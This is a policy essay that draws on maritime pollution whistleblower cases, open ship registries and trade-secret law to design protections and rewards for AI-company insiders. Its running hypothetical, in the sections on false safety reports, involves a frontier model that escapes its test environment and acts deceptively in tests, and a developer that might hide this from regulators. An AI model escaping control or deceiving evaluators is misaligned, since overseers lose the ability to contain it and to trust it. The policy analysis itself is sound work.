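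### The Overseas Shipholding Group tankers

In 2007 the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group (OSG) agreed to pay $37 million over pollution and false records involving 12 ships. A judge in Boston awarded 12 current and former crew members $437,500 each, according to the US Department of Justice's *Tanker Company Sentenced for Concealing Deliberate Vessel Pollution* (2007). According to the *Government's Amended Motion for Whistleblower Awards* (March 2007), only $10.5 million of the fines fell under APPS, so the court could award at most half of that, $5.25 million, and prosecutors proposed equal shares.

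All 12 were foreign, and some found it very hard to reach an American official. In Portland, Maine, the second engineer Julius As-Il slipped a terminal worker a note for the Coast Guard. The note explained how the chief engineer used a screwdriver to keep the overboard valve open. On the back As-Il wrote: "Pls. Make it appear like it's a routine inspection. Keep my i ..." The worker gave the note to a supervisor, who told an OSG manager.

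In Wilmington, North Carolina, Joemarie Bantigue, a ship's fourth engineer, asked a dock guard to help him contact the Coast Guard. The guard called the ship's agent, who called the captain. The captain sent Bantigue to a hotel and arranged for him to fly home to the Philippines the next morning. The hotel's night clerk helped Bantigue reach the Coast Guard, and a federal agent found him waiting for his taxi to the airport. He had brought metal discs that he said the crew had used to redirect the flow, and a sheet of tank measurements that contradicted the record book.

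The Coast Guard handled a call from the Pacific Ruby more carefully. The third engineer had reported on behalf of himself and three colleagues, who feared for their safety. Inspectors first made what looked like an ordinary visit, found no obvious violation and took care not to reveal that anyone had called. Three days later they returned with OSG's consent, and one of the four told them where to find the evidence. Trained inspectors had already examined the ship and its record book without finding the bypass, which is good evidence of how much they needed the crew's help.

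None of the 12 asked for a reward during the investigation, and prosecutors didn't tell them that one was possible. The money therefore can't explain why they came forward. Prosecutors argued that paying them might encourage crews on other ships to come forward.

### The Caribbean Princess

In August 2013 a newly hired British engineer on the cruise ship Caribbean Princess found that colleagues had used a "magic pipe" to dump oily waste off the coast of England. He photographed the pipe, resigned when the ship reached Southampton and reported the dumping to the British regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA). According to the US Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution*, senior engineers then removed the pipe and told subordinates to lie. The MCA sent the US Coast Guard photographs from before and after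 the removal, and American inspectors examined the ship when it reached New York in September.

The engineers had dumped about 4,227 gallons some 23 miles off England while running clean seawater through the monitoring equipment to create a false digital record. Investigators later found that the ship had been making illegal discharges since 2005 and that four other Princess ships had used related methods. Princess agreed in 2016 to plead guilty and pay $40 million. The judge awarded the engineer $1 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*.

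This case comes closest to what the London evaluator would need. An engineer in Britain reported a California-based company to a British official, and a court in Miami punished the company and awarded the engineer money. The outcome depended on the MCA passing on the evidence and the ship sailing to New York. It also took more than three years, and the engineer had long since quit the job by then.

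### What crew members pay for coming forward

Retaliation can begin well before any reward. In March 2021, a crew member on the Gannet Bulker, a ship registered in the Marshall Islands, told the Coast Guard through social media that the crew had pumped oily water overboard near New Orleans. Officers knew who had reported them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty to Dumping Oily Waste into U.S. Waters*, senior officers wrote false, backdated personnel evaluations to discredit the whistleblower. The company that managed the ship admitted the retaliation when it pleaded guilty in 2025. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al* (2026) records a $1.75 million fine in October 2025, more than four years after the message.

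Witnesses may also be unable to go home. The Coast Guard lets a ship under investigation sail if the owner signs an agreement to post a bond, put ashore the crew members whom investigators need, and keep paying their wages and housing. The owner must also ask them to surrender their passports, although the crew do not sign the agreement. The Columbian's *After 379 days stuck in San Diego, sailors who witnessed environmental crime* (2023) reports that six sailors from the MV Donald spent more than a year in California although nobody accused them of anything. One had not yet met his first child. They petitioned to give recorded testimony and leave, but a magistrate judge refused because, legally, they were not in detention.

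The company's criminal fine in that case was $937,500. If the court paid the full half to the five crew members who testified for the government, each would receive $93,750, or about $247 for every day in San Diego, on top of wages.

The MV Donald was an extreme case, but long delays are common. National Law Review's *MARPOL SOS* (2024), an article critical of the Coast Guard, puts the average time from the first inspection to a plea or indictment at about 265 days between 2010 and 2023. The Coast Guard limited these agreements to 120 days until about 2010, when it dropped the limit because it suspected some defence lawyers of stalling. The article proposes a limit of 180 days. A crew that goes home may scatter across several oceans before the trial, which makes prosecution harder, but recorded testimony can solve much of this problem. In 2019 a court ordered prosecutors to question a Filipino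 chief engineer and let him leave after almost seven months, according to Winston & Strawn's *Two Significant Developments in US MARPOL Compliance Enforcement* (2019).

It is harder to find out what happens to award recipients' careers. The OSG prosecutors wrote that crew members who cooperate risk never working at sea again, and several of the 12 thought their jobs or physical safety were under threat. This is evidence that crew members feared the consequences of cooperating, but there seems to be no published count of how many award recipients found another ship.

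### Late and staged reports

Shipping lawyers object that the awards reward the wrong behaviour. An engineer who sees a bypass pipe in March could tell the company, which might remove it that week, or film it until June, wait for a US port and ask for half the fine. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* argues that large payments for such conduct encourage non-compliance, and that courts should ask how long the informant waited, whether they ignored other officials who could have helped and whether they allowed the pollution to continue. Lloyd's List reports the same concern, but also that experts consider these offences extremely difficult to uncover without a whistleblower.

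Informants have an incentive to wait, because a longer fraud may bring a larger fine. But waiting is also risky, since a colleague may report first, the officers may remove the pipe, or the informant's contract may end. Some people also delay because they are afraid. Wilfredo Larutin, the fitter on OSG's Uranus, objected when officers ordered him to make a bypass pipe. They threatened to send him home with a bad evaluation, so he made it and kept a secret journal of the dates they used it. A court that refused awards to everyone who waited would refuse them to people like Larutin.

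Several of the 12 informants in the OSG record tried the company first, which also weakens the assumption that informants skip it. On the Pacific Sapphire, the captain refused to let two crew members speak to a visiting manager, and the chief engineer refused to make repairs. Another engineer emailed OSG from an internet café because he feared the ship's officers could see who had used the company's reporting system.

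Someone could also stage a violation by rigging a hose, photographing it and blaming the chief engineer. The law firm that counted the 100 cases replies that no reported case involves a whistleblower punished for inaccurate information, but that could also mean that nobody looked. A better reply is that a photograph alone rarely wins an award. Payment requires a conviction, and in the OSG cases investigators compared each story with tank measurements, ship's equipment and other witnesses. Judges also decide whether to pay and how much. This discretion can favour the informant too. According to TradeWinds, a court awarded $225,000 to Jaroslav Hornof, an engineer who had documented a bypass, over the US government's objection.

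Judges could use the same discretion to cut the award of anyone who had a safe way to report the dumping but let it continue. The case for such a rule is stronger in AI, because an insider who waited for a dangerous model to go on sale might earn a larger award while the public faced the risk.

### A study of 30 whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) tried to find out what moves people to report. They randomly sampled 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields, and gave a range where the sources did not settle a point.

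At least 87% of the whistleblowers had some moral motive, at least 33% held a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of cases. Reporting harmed the whistleblower's career in 43–57% of cases and helped it in 17–30%. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and by their last report at least 83% had done so. At least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act.

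Beri and Baker recommend an office for AI whistleblowers that would accept anonymous tips, advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, and pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays 10–30% of the penalty. They suggest a higher share for AI because insiders give up so much. They would also offer foreign informants S visas, which admit people to the United States to help with investigations. Staying in America was a hardship for the sailors of the MV Donald, but it might benefit an evaluator who is about to lose a British visa.

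The sample limits what the study can prove. Everyone in it reported, succeeded and became well known, and 73% of the cases were American. Only 13% sought anonymity, probably because people who stay anonymous seldom become famous. Even if the sample were representative of all whistleblowers, finding moral motives in 26 of 30 cases would be compatible with a true share of about 70% to 95%.

The figure for financial motives is especially easy to misread because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. People who would have reported only if paid could hardly appear in the sample. Beri and Baker therefore base their case for rewards mainly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record. They concede that the experiments give conflicting results on whether payment weakens moral motives.

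### An illustrative break-even calculation

For someone thinking only about money, reporting pays when

p × A > q × L

where p is the chance of an award, A its size, q the chance of retaliation and L the earnings lost if it happens. The examples below set q at 60%, within the range that Beri and Baker found. The other assumptions are invented.

A seafarer who earns $1,500 a month for nine months a year makes $13,500 annually, so losing five years of work would cost $67,500. At a 60% chance of that loss, the expected loss is $40,500. The average APPS award is $160,000, so the expected award exceeds the expected loss if the chance of an award is above about 25%. An AI researcher would lose $2 million in unvested shares, leaving salary aside, for an expected loss of $1.2 million at the same 60% chance. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and pays informants nothing, but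 the table shows what they would receive if California copied APPS and paid them half the penalty.

| Who reports | Loss if retaliation happens | Expected loss | Award | Chance of an award needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seafarer, five years without work | $67,500 | $40,500 | $160,000 | 25% |
| The same seafarer, with an award like OSG's | $67,500 | $40,500 | $437,500 | 9% |
| Seafarer, 20 years without work | $270,000 | $162,000 | $160,000 | Over 100% |
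| AI researcher, half of one maximum SB 53 penalty | $2 million | $1.2 million | $500,000 | 240% |
| AI researcher, half of ten such penalties | $2 million | $1.2 million | $5 million | 24% |

Where the last column exceeds 100%, a person who reports can expect to lose money however good the evidence. An average award doesn't make up for a permanent blacklist even at a seafarer's wages, though a seafarer who found work ashore would lose less. If a new employer replaced half of the researcher's lost shares, the expected loss would fall to $600,000, which is still more than the award for a single violation.

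Better protection can do more than a larger reward. If it cut the chance of retaliation from 60% to 20%, the seafarer in the first row would need only an 8% chance of an award to break even. The researcher's expected loss would fall to $400,000, which an award of half of one SB 53 penalty could then offset if the chance of receiving it were 80%.

The chance of an award is the hardest number to estimate. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people, fewer than one for every 500 tips. Many of those tips were useless, so an insider with test logs would have much better odds, but nobody can say how much better. The formula also values an uncertain award at its average, although a seafarer with a family to feed may not be able to wait four years for a payment that might never come. It also leaves out conscience, which can lead people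 to report without any promise of money, as the OSG crew members did.

### A false safety report as the local offence

SB 53 already has a rule that could serve some of the same purposes as the record book. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also must not misstate their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, according to the clause quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith does not violate the rule.

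Large developers also have to send California a summary of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months, and these summaries could turn out to be false. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the EU, signatories of the code of practice report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

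Suppose the developer in the London case falsely told California that no test had shown any loss of control. The tests took place in London, but the company would have made the statement in California. The Attorney General could sue over it without any authority over the London office or the evaluator's job, much as prosecutors in Philadelphia needed no jurisdiction over the open sea. A false report to the AI Office in Brussels could likewise bring a fine.

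Proving the statement false would be harder than in shipping. MARPOL requires an entry for every discharge, so a missing entry makes the oil record book false, but SB 53 requires far less detail. As Kodama and Chen note, deceptive behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count as a reportable incident, so the developer might not have to include the London escape in its incident reports. The good-faith exception would also protect a release team that disclosed the result and explained why it thought the test was faulty. The rule would work best against a developer that denied the result or described its tests in a way that hid it.

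The Attorney General also has less leverage than the Coast Guard. A single maximum penalty equals 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer tier, and a much smaller share for the leading ones. It is a civil penalty, whereas the chief engineer of the Gannet Bulker went to prison for a year and a day. The Coast Guard can also hold a ship until the owner posts a bond. California can reach the assets of a company headquartered there, but a foreign developer might have nothing in the state to seize.

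The EU's fines are large enough to fund substantial rewards. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million. A 10% share of that is $30 million, and the researcher in the table would need only a 4% chance of receiving it. But the AI Act, like SB 53, provides no rewards for informants.

If either legislature added a reward, it should copy APPS in paying anyone whose information leads to a penalty. California could then pay the London evaluator, whom SB 53 doesn't protect from dismissal. Staff of outside testing organisations could also be useful informants because, as Gitau and colleagues point out, they may see evidence of a developer misreporting results to regulators. Beri and Baker would perhaps pay less to auditors, who are already paid to find problems, but an unpaid evaluator who risks losing access to the model has a better claim to a reward.

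A reward clause would achieve little, though, unless developers had to file statements that an outsider could check. Regulators could ask how many times a model left its test environment, in how many runs, and whether any tester had objected to the release. An insider with the logs could show that an answer was false, as Bantigue did with a sheet of tank measurements.

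## Choosing a lenient jurisdiction

A shipowner who dislikes one country's rules can register the ship in another. The ship, its crew and the owner's office can stay where they are, but a different government becomes responsible for conditions on board. If AI companies could do something similar, California's and Britain's protections for insiders would be worth much less.

### How a ship changes flag

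To change a ship's flag, the owner proves ownership to the new registry, shows that the ship is insured and has passed its surveys, and gets the old registry to delete the ship from its register, because a ship may fly only one flag. A bank with a mortgage on the ship normally has to agree. Most of this is paperwork, and many registries grant provisional registration within days.

Registration fees depend on the registry and the size of the ship. For a large cargo ship they usually come to thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, plus the cost of surveys and lawyers, while the ship may be worth tens of millions. If changing registry cost $100,000 in all, and cheaper crew and lower taxes saved $12,500 a month, the owner would recover the money in eight months.

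The crew's contracts don't necessarily end when the flag changes, but the law around them changes. If both countries have joined the MLC, the minimum standards stay the same on paper, but the penalties for victimisation, the compensation for unfair dismissal and the officials who respond to complaints may differ. The old maritime labour certificate lapses, and the new flag state can issue an interim one for up to six months, during which the ship needs no declaration of compliance.

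Crews sometimes lose a remedy altogether. If a container ship moved from the American register to Liberia's and passed to a foreign owner, the Seaman's Protection Act would no longer cover its crew.

### Open registries and the "genuine link"

Panama opened its register to foreign owners in 1922 and Liberia did the same in 1948, according to Cui and colleagues. Norway, Greece and Denmark later loosened their rules to avoid losing their fleets, in some cases by creating a second register for international shipping.

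Open registries now dominate world shipping. On 1 January 2026, Liberia's fleet could carry 447 million deadweight tons, Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Those are roughly 18%, 14% and 13% of the world total of about 2.5 billion. The ten largest open registries hold 55% of the total, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* from ISL, a German shipping research institute.

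The UN law of the sea convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) traces the phrase to the 1950s, when international lawyers doubted that small states could control ships whose owners lived abroad. An early draft made the link a condition for other countries to recognise a ship's nationality, but governments dropped that condition in 1958.

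The omission mattered in the Saiga case of 1999. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because that country had no jurisdiction over the ship's owner or operator. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument, holding that the link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties better and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor control can report it to the flag state, but that government presumably has the least interest in receiving the report.

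Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the tribunal was right, because a small state can control a foreign-owned fleet if it wants to. It can hire good surveyors, open offices in a few major ports and remove bad ships from the register. Private firms run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries, which both have good reputations. Gabon also handed its registry to a private company, based in the United Arab Emirates, and by 2024 the registry was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage because it took in tankers that carry sanctioned oil. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that other states may refuse to recognise the flag of a country that deliberately shelters such ships.

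### Registries that do not exist

Some owners claim a flag without registering their ships. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first brought the problem to the International Maritime Organization (IMO) in 2017, when it reported about 73 ships using its flag fraudulently, according to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*. In the year to April 2026, the count of fraudulently flagged ships was 529, and criminal groups had misused the flags of nearly 40 countries (Maritimafrica's *IMO approves new guidelines on ship registration*).

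Fraudsters also set up entire fake registries. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* (2026) reports that the shipping data firm Windward identified 20 of them in early 2026. Sint Maarten, in the Caribbean, has no international registry, yet Asia-Pacific port inspectors examined ships flying its flag 39 times between 2023 and 2025 and detained them seven times.

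A ship with a false flag is legally stateless, so any country may enforce its laws against it. That helps navies more than deckhands, who may not know they have no flag state to complain to. In April 2026 the IMO's Legal Committee approved guidelines under which registries should check a ship's identity, owner and insurance. They are voluntary, according to the *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) from LISCR, the Virginia company that runs Liberia's registry.

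### Is there a race to the bottom?

The US Federal Maritime Commission is investigating whether countries compete for registration fees by cutting standards. Shipping Australia's *US launches investigation into flagging practices / global shipping regulatory system* quotes the Commission's claim that some countries are in a "race to the bottom". Inspection results from 2023 to 2025 show that the biggest open registries do not have the worst ships, as would be expected if the whole industry were in such a race. The table's detention rates come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List* (2026), and its abandonment count comes from the ITF's *Seafarer abandonment crisis*.

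| Flag | Detention rate, Europe and Canada | Detention rate, Asia-Pacific | Abandonments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 3.2% | 2.7% | 11 or fewer |
| Liberia | 4.4% | 3.5% | 17 |
| Panama | 5.9% | 4.5% | 68 |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 11.3% | 26.1% | 40 |
| Palau | 11.6% | 16.7% | 21 |
| Comoros | 23.2% | 14.5% | 34 |
| Tanzania | 28.8% | 20.4% | 41 |
| Cameroon | 31.9% | 23.9% | 12 |

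The three largest registers are on the Paris MoU's white list and have the Tokyo MoU's top rating. According to the Hong Kong Shipowners Association (2026), the five largest open registers each have at most one negative mark on the 19 criteria in a table compiled by ICS, a shipowners' association. Shipowners have an interest in that result, but the port inspectors' figures are consistent with it. Much smaller flags have the worst results.

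DeSombre found in *Flagging Standards* that lax standards lose their advantage when ports, international organisations and unions together exclude low-standard ships from the benefits of world trade. Open registries then have to raise their standards, while traditional maritime countries lower theirs somewhat to compete. On this account, many registries move towards the middle, which is better for a seafarer on a Liberian ship and perhaps slightly worse for one on a Norwegian ship.

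Panama returned to the Paris MoU white list in July 2026 after several years on the grey list. Its officials credit stricter checks on ships that apply to join, closer monitoring of ships with a bad history and more cancelled registrations, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"* (2026). Panama had been under pressure from competing registries, which seems to have pushed its standards up.

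But the owner of a ship that Panama strikes off can look for a registry that will still take it, and some registries specialise in such customers. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, followed 7,500 ships through six years of inspections. They asked whether owners change flag or classification society to avoid future inspections, since inspectors use both in deciding which ships to inspect. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change both, and ships that had changed before were more likely to do so again.

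This is consistent with owners changing flags to avoid inspectors, but doesn't prove it. Owners also sell bad ships more often, and a new owner may prefer another flag. Some of the ships may have moved because a stricter registry expelled them. Whatever the reason, the effect on crews is much the same, because the ships that most need supervision tend to move to the flags that supervise least. There is a race to the bottom in this part of the fleet, and the seafarers who most need a working complaint system are likely to be on those ships.

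### Abandoned crews

Abandonment is the clearest sign that a flag state has failed its seafarers. Under the MLC, an owner abandons a seafarer by failing to pay for their journey home, leaving them without necessary support, or cutting ties with them, which includes not paying their wages for at least two months.

The ITF counted 410 abandoned ships and 6,223 abandoned seafarers in 2025, up from 312 and 4,726 the year before. The owners owed the crews $25.8 million, of which the ITF recovered $16.5 million, or 64%. The debt averages about $4,100 per person, which is a small sum for a shipping company but several months' pay for many seafarers. The joint ILO and IMO database has nearly the same totals. The Nautical Institute's *Legal Issues at the IMO* (2026) reports that the database's 409 cases involved 364 vessels, so some owners must have abandoned crews on the same ship more than once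 in a year.

The rise since 2019, when the ITF counted 42 ships, probably overstates how much conditions have worsened. The ITF reported 98% of the 2025 cases, so the total depends partly on how hard its staff look for them. But better counting alone can't easily explain a 31% jump in one year.

Ships under flags of convenience, the ITF's term for open registries it objects to, made up 82% of the abandonment cases. The ITF estimates that only about 30% of the world's ships fly such flags, which would make abandonment roughly eleven times as likely on those ships as on others. But the ITF decides which flags are on its list, and it added Tuvalu and Guinea-Bissau in 2025 in response to growing concerns, according to IMHF's *Seafarer abandonment in 2025 poised to shatter 2024 record* (2025). If a bad record helps put a flag on the list, the ratio partly reflects how the ITF chooses flags.

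Abandonment rates also differ widely within the group. Based on ISL's fleet counts of about 7,200 Panamanian and 5,400 Liberian ships, there are around 9 cases per 1,000 ships for Panama and 3 for Liberia, against a world average of about 4. Panamanian ships can pass inspections in Europe and still have more than twice the average rate of abandonment, perhaps because an owner can become insolvent even when the ship is sound.

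Some registries respond to an abandonment by deleting the ship from their register. LISCR reports that the IMO's Legal Committee concluded in April that deletion does not end a flag state's existing duties. The rule is sensible, but a crew with no food would still have to enforce it against a government that no longer lists their ship.

### Compulsory insurance

In 2014 the ILO's members amended the Maritime Labour Convention to require shipowners to carry insurance or another financial guarantee against abandonment, and the rule took effect in 2017. Seafarers can claim directly from the insurer without first suing the owner, who may be hidden behind a shell company. According to the text reproduced by EU Monitor, the amendment covers the journey home, reasonable expenses and up to four months of unpaid wages. A seafarer on $1,500 a month who has gone ten months without pay would receive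 $6,000 of the $15,000 owed.

In 185 of the 410 cases in 2025 (45%), the ship had no guarantee, although flag states are supposed to check for one. The Legal Committee believes that valid guarantees improve outcomes for crews, according to BIMCO's *IMO Legal Committee advances work on liability, seafarer protection* (2026). The committee is probably right, but owners who pay for insurance are also more likely to settle a debt.

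Insurance against an owner's neglect is of little use to a crew if the insurer waits for the owner's consent. Four Indian seafarers had been on the Eleen Armonia, off Nigeria, without pay since June 2025. One of them told the ITF that an insurer contacted them in December and offered to help them leave, then said it was waiting for the company's permission. The company had not answered for a week.

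Further amendments to the MLC, due to take effect in December 2027, clarify what owners must pay for seafarers' journeys home. IHRB points out that the amendments do little about weak flag states, so they may not reach the ships where most abandonments happen.

### Agreements that follow the owner

The ITF has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948. Besides lobbying governments, it persuades owners to sign collective agreements that set pay and conditions on a ship whatever flag it flies. Because these agreements are contracts, changing the ship's registry does not cancel them. The campaign has relied heavily on dockworkers' unions, whose members may refuse to unload a ship if its owner won't sign.

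ITF inspectors inspected flag-of-convenience ships more than 9,000 times in 2025 and recovered $45.2 million in wages. Ships without an ITF agreement accounted for 4,074 of the inspections and $31.8 million of the wages, or about $7,800 per inspection, compared with roughly $2,700 on ships with an agreement. Signing an agreement probably improves owners' behaviour, but decent owners are also more willing to sign, and inspectors may visit ships without one mainly after a complaint.

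Owners can imitate these agreements too. The ITF says that the Eleen Armonia's owner, Eleen Marine, had bought agreements from a sham union in Slovenia that operates alongside a company selling anti-union services. Such a contract is labelled as a union agreement, but nobody independent of the owner enforces it.

In September 2025, India's shipping authority told crewing agencies to stop recruiting Indians for 86 ships linked to repeated abandonment, and to help those already on board get home with their wages. Agencies that disobey can lose their licences. India doesn't need the flag state's cooperation because it controls the supply of labour.

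### What AI companies have done

Unlike a ship, an AI company has no flag, but it can decide where its people work, which company employs them, whether they are employees, and where it sells its products. Companies have already used most of these options, usually for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing.

Regulators take the possibility of a move seriously. When California's Attorney General accepted OpenAI's restructuring plan in October 2025, the concessions he announced included the company's commitment to stay in the state. Manus, a smaller start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. It reportedly took about 40 technical staff and dismissed most of its other employees in China. Manus built its agents on other companies' models, so it had no large training operation to leave behind.

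Companies have also held products back. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules there were unpredictable. Its main complaint was about data protection.

The use of contractors abroad is older. OpenAI paid Sama, a firm whose staff in Kenya labelled violent and abusive text. Sama also supplied content moderators to Meta, and after a mass dismissal in 2023 more than 180 of them sued Sama and Meta. They alleged, among other things, that the firm taking over the work had blacklisted them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal let the case go ahead, so at least one court was willing to hear a claim against the company that used the contractor. The moderators had the same problem as the London evaluator in the contractor variant,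 although they were not testing frontier models for danger.

A company's location can affect an insider's freedom even when nobody chose it for that purpose. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some London staff to non-compete clauses of up to a year, which California law would void. A researcher who resigns over safety might then have to wait up to a year before joining a rival. DeepMind was based in London before Google bought it, so its location isn't evidence that Google chose London to restrict staff.

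None of these cases shows a company moving people in order to weaken their protection when they report a danger, though this remains possible and some forms of it would be easy.

### What a company could do on paper

The closest an AI company could come to changing a ship's flag would be to have another company in its group sign the worker's contract, or to write a different governing law into it, without moving the worker. This would do little to weaken the protection of an evaluator in London, because British protection depends mainly on where the person works.

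Replacing employees with contractors would work better, because SB 53 does not cover contractors. A developer in San Francisco could give some of its testing to an outside firm, and those testers would lack the Act's protection even if they worked in the same office and ran the same tests as employees. California's strict test for who counts as an independent contractor makes it risky to relabel existing staff, but using people employed by a genuine contracting firm would not violate it. Developers also have good reasons to use outside testers, so an authority would find it hard to tell whether a developer was using them to avoid the Act.

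A company could also move a safety team within the United States. Texas has no general whistleblower law for private employees, and its courts protect them from dismissal mainly when they refuse to commit a crime. A tester who transferred from San Francisco to Austin would need no visa and might pay less tax, but would probably lose the protection of California's SB 53.

### The cost of moving people and data centres

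| Move | What has to move | Likely cost | Effect on insiders' protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship changes flag | The registration | Small beside the ship's value; days or weeks | New flag law for the whole crew |
| Another group company becomes the employer | A contract | Legal fees | Little, if the place of work stays the same |
| A contractor supplies testers in California | The work | The contractor's margin | SB 53 no longer covers the testers |
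| The next testers work in Singapore | Nothing | Recruitment and office space | New staff probably lack British and American protection |
| An existing team moves abroad | People and families | Millions of dollars; months; resignations | Old protections probably end once the move is permanent |
| A data centre moves | Buildings, chips and power supply | Billions of dollars; years | Almost none |

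Data centres are the hardest part of an AI company to move, but their location matters least to insiders' legal protection. Researchers use them over a network, and which employment law applies generally depends on where the researcher works. A developer could keep all its chips in Texas and still change its testers' rights by basing the testers in another jurisdiction.

Moving researchers abroad is harder than changing a ship's flag, but money may not be the main obstacle. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue moves 30 testers abroad at $150,000 each, and ten of them resign at a cost of $1 million each in recruitment and delay. The total is $14.5 million, or about 0.15% of revenue. A shipowner who spends $100,000 to reflag a ship that earns $7 million a year gives up 1.4% of the ship's revenue. The developer can afford the move more easily, but it would lose a third of a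 specialised team, and the people who resigned would know why it had moved the work.

A shipowner who chooses a lenient flag saves on wages and taxes every month. An AI company that chose a lenient country would only reduce the chance that an insider's warning reaches an authority, and few companies would count that as a saving. Companies therefore seem unlikely to move their safety teams to lenient countries en masse. More probably, a company will open an office in Singapore to serve its customers, hire testers there for their skill, and end up with a growing share of its insiders outside any strong law without having planned it.

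Withholding a model from Europe costs sales instead. If a fifth of that developer's revenue came from the EU, a month without European sales would cost about $167 million. Holding back one new model would cost much less, because customers would keep paying for the old ones. A developer facing an awkward question from the AI Office could afford to wait, at least for a while. The evaluator's employment rights in London would stay the same, but the authority with the most direct power over the model would have less leverage over the developer.

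An AI developer could copy the ITF's remedy by promising everyone with access to its models the same protection, wherever they work and whoever pays them. The parent company would have to sign, since it makes the decisions and owns the shares. Enforcement would be harder than in shipping because AI has no equivalent of the dockworkers who refuse to handle cargo, and few AI insiders belong to a union. Each insider would therefore need the right to enforce the promise in a court they could reach. Without that right, the promise could end up like the agreements that Eleen Marine bought.

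## Giving technical secrets to a foreign authority

Even if a developer promised never to punish an insider for warning a foreign regulator, prosecutors could still bring charges. Seafarers seldom face this risk, because their evidence is of little use to anyone but the authorities. The metal discs and tank measurements that Joemarie Bantigue gave a federal agent would not have helped a rival shipping company or a foreign army. An AI insider's evidence may be a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. Governments may also restrict its export or classify it. An insider could therefore break the law by sending a foreign regulator a file that could be lawfully reported at home.

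### The American immunity for trade secrets

Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected some people who reveal trade secrets to report wrongdoing. The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* (2018) exempts a person from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose the secret in confidence to "a Federal, State, or local government official", directly or indirectly, or to an attorney. They must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

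A foreign regulator almost certainly falls outside the first condition. A neighbouring clause refers to "a State, or a political subdivision of a State", which plainly means an American state, and elsewhere in the same chapter Congress wrote "foreign government" when it meant one. A lawyer might argue that a report to the EU's AI Office was made "indirectly" to an American official. That would work only if the AI Office were passing the report on, and the London evaluator wants the AI Office itself to act.

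The immunity refers to "law" without limiting it to US law, so on its face it lets an insider tell California's Attorney General, or a lawyer, about a suspected breach of the EU's AI Act. But it doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, as LawAI points out. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, the section counts contractors and consultants as employees but does not excuse anyone who breaks into a system to get the material.

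An insider without immunity risks a civil suit from the company and, less likely, a criminal charge. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section makes it a crime to transmit a trade secret without authorisation, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The ordinary offence of trade-secret theft requires an intent to benefit someone economically, which a safety report would rarely involve. The espionage offence covers non-economic benefits too, and a foreign regulator arguably benefits from learning of a danger.

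Prosecutors don't appear to have charged anyone for warning a friendly regulator about a safety problem, and lawyers could dispute whether the European Commission counts as a foreign government. Still, few evaluators would want to risk being the first person charged. Working in London might not protect them, because the law covers foreigners abroad if part of the offence takes place in the United States. A prosecutor could argue that downloading logs from a server in California meets that condition.

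### What European and British law allow

European law is more generous. Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) requires courts to reject a company's claim against someone who revealed a secret to expose misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if that person acted to protect the general public interest. The article does not limit who may receive the secret.

Under Article 21 of the Whistleblower Directive, people who follow the directive's procedures are not liable for breaking a restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the report was necessary to reveal a breach. They are also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. An engineer in Dublin who sent the AI Office a confidential test report could use this defence in an Irish court. But a court in San Francisco need not apply Article 21, and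 the engineer's share agreement may well name an American court for disputes.

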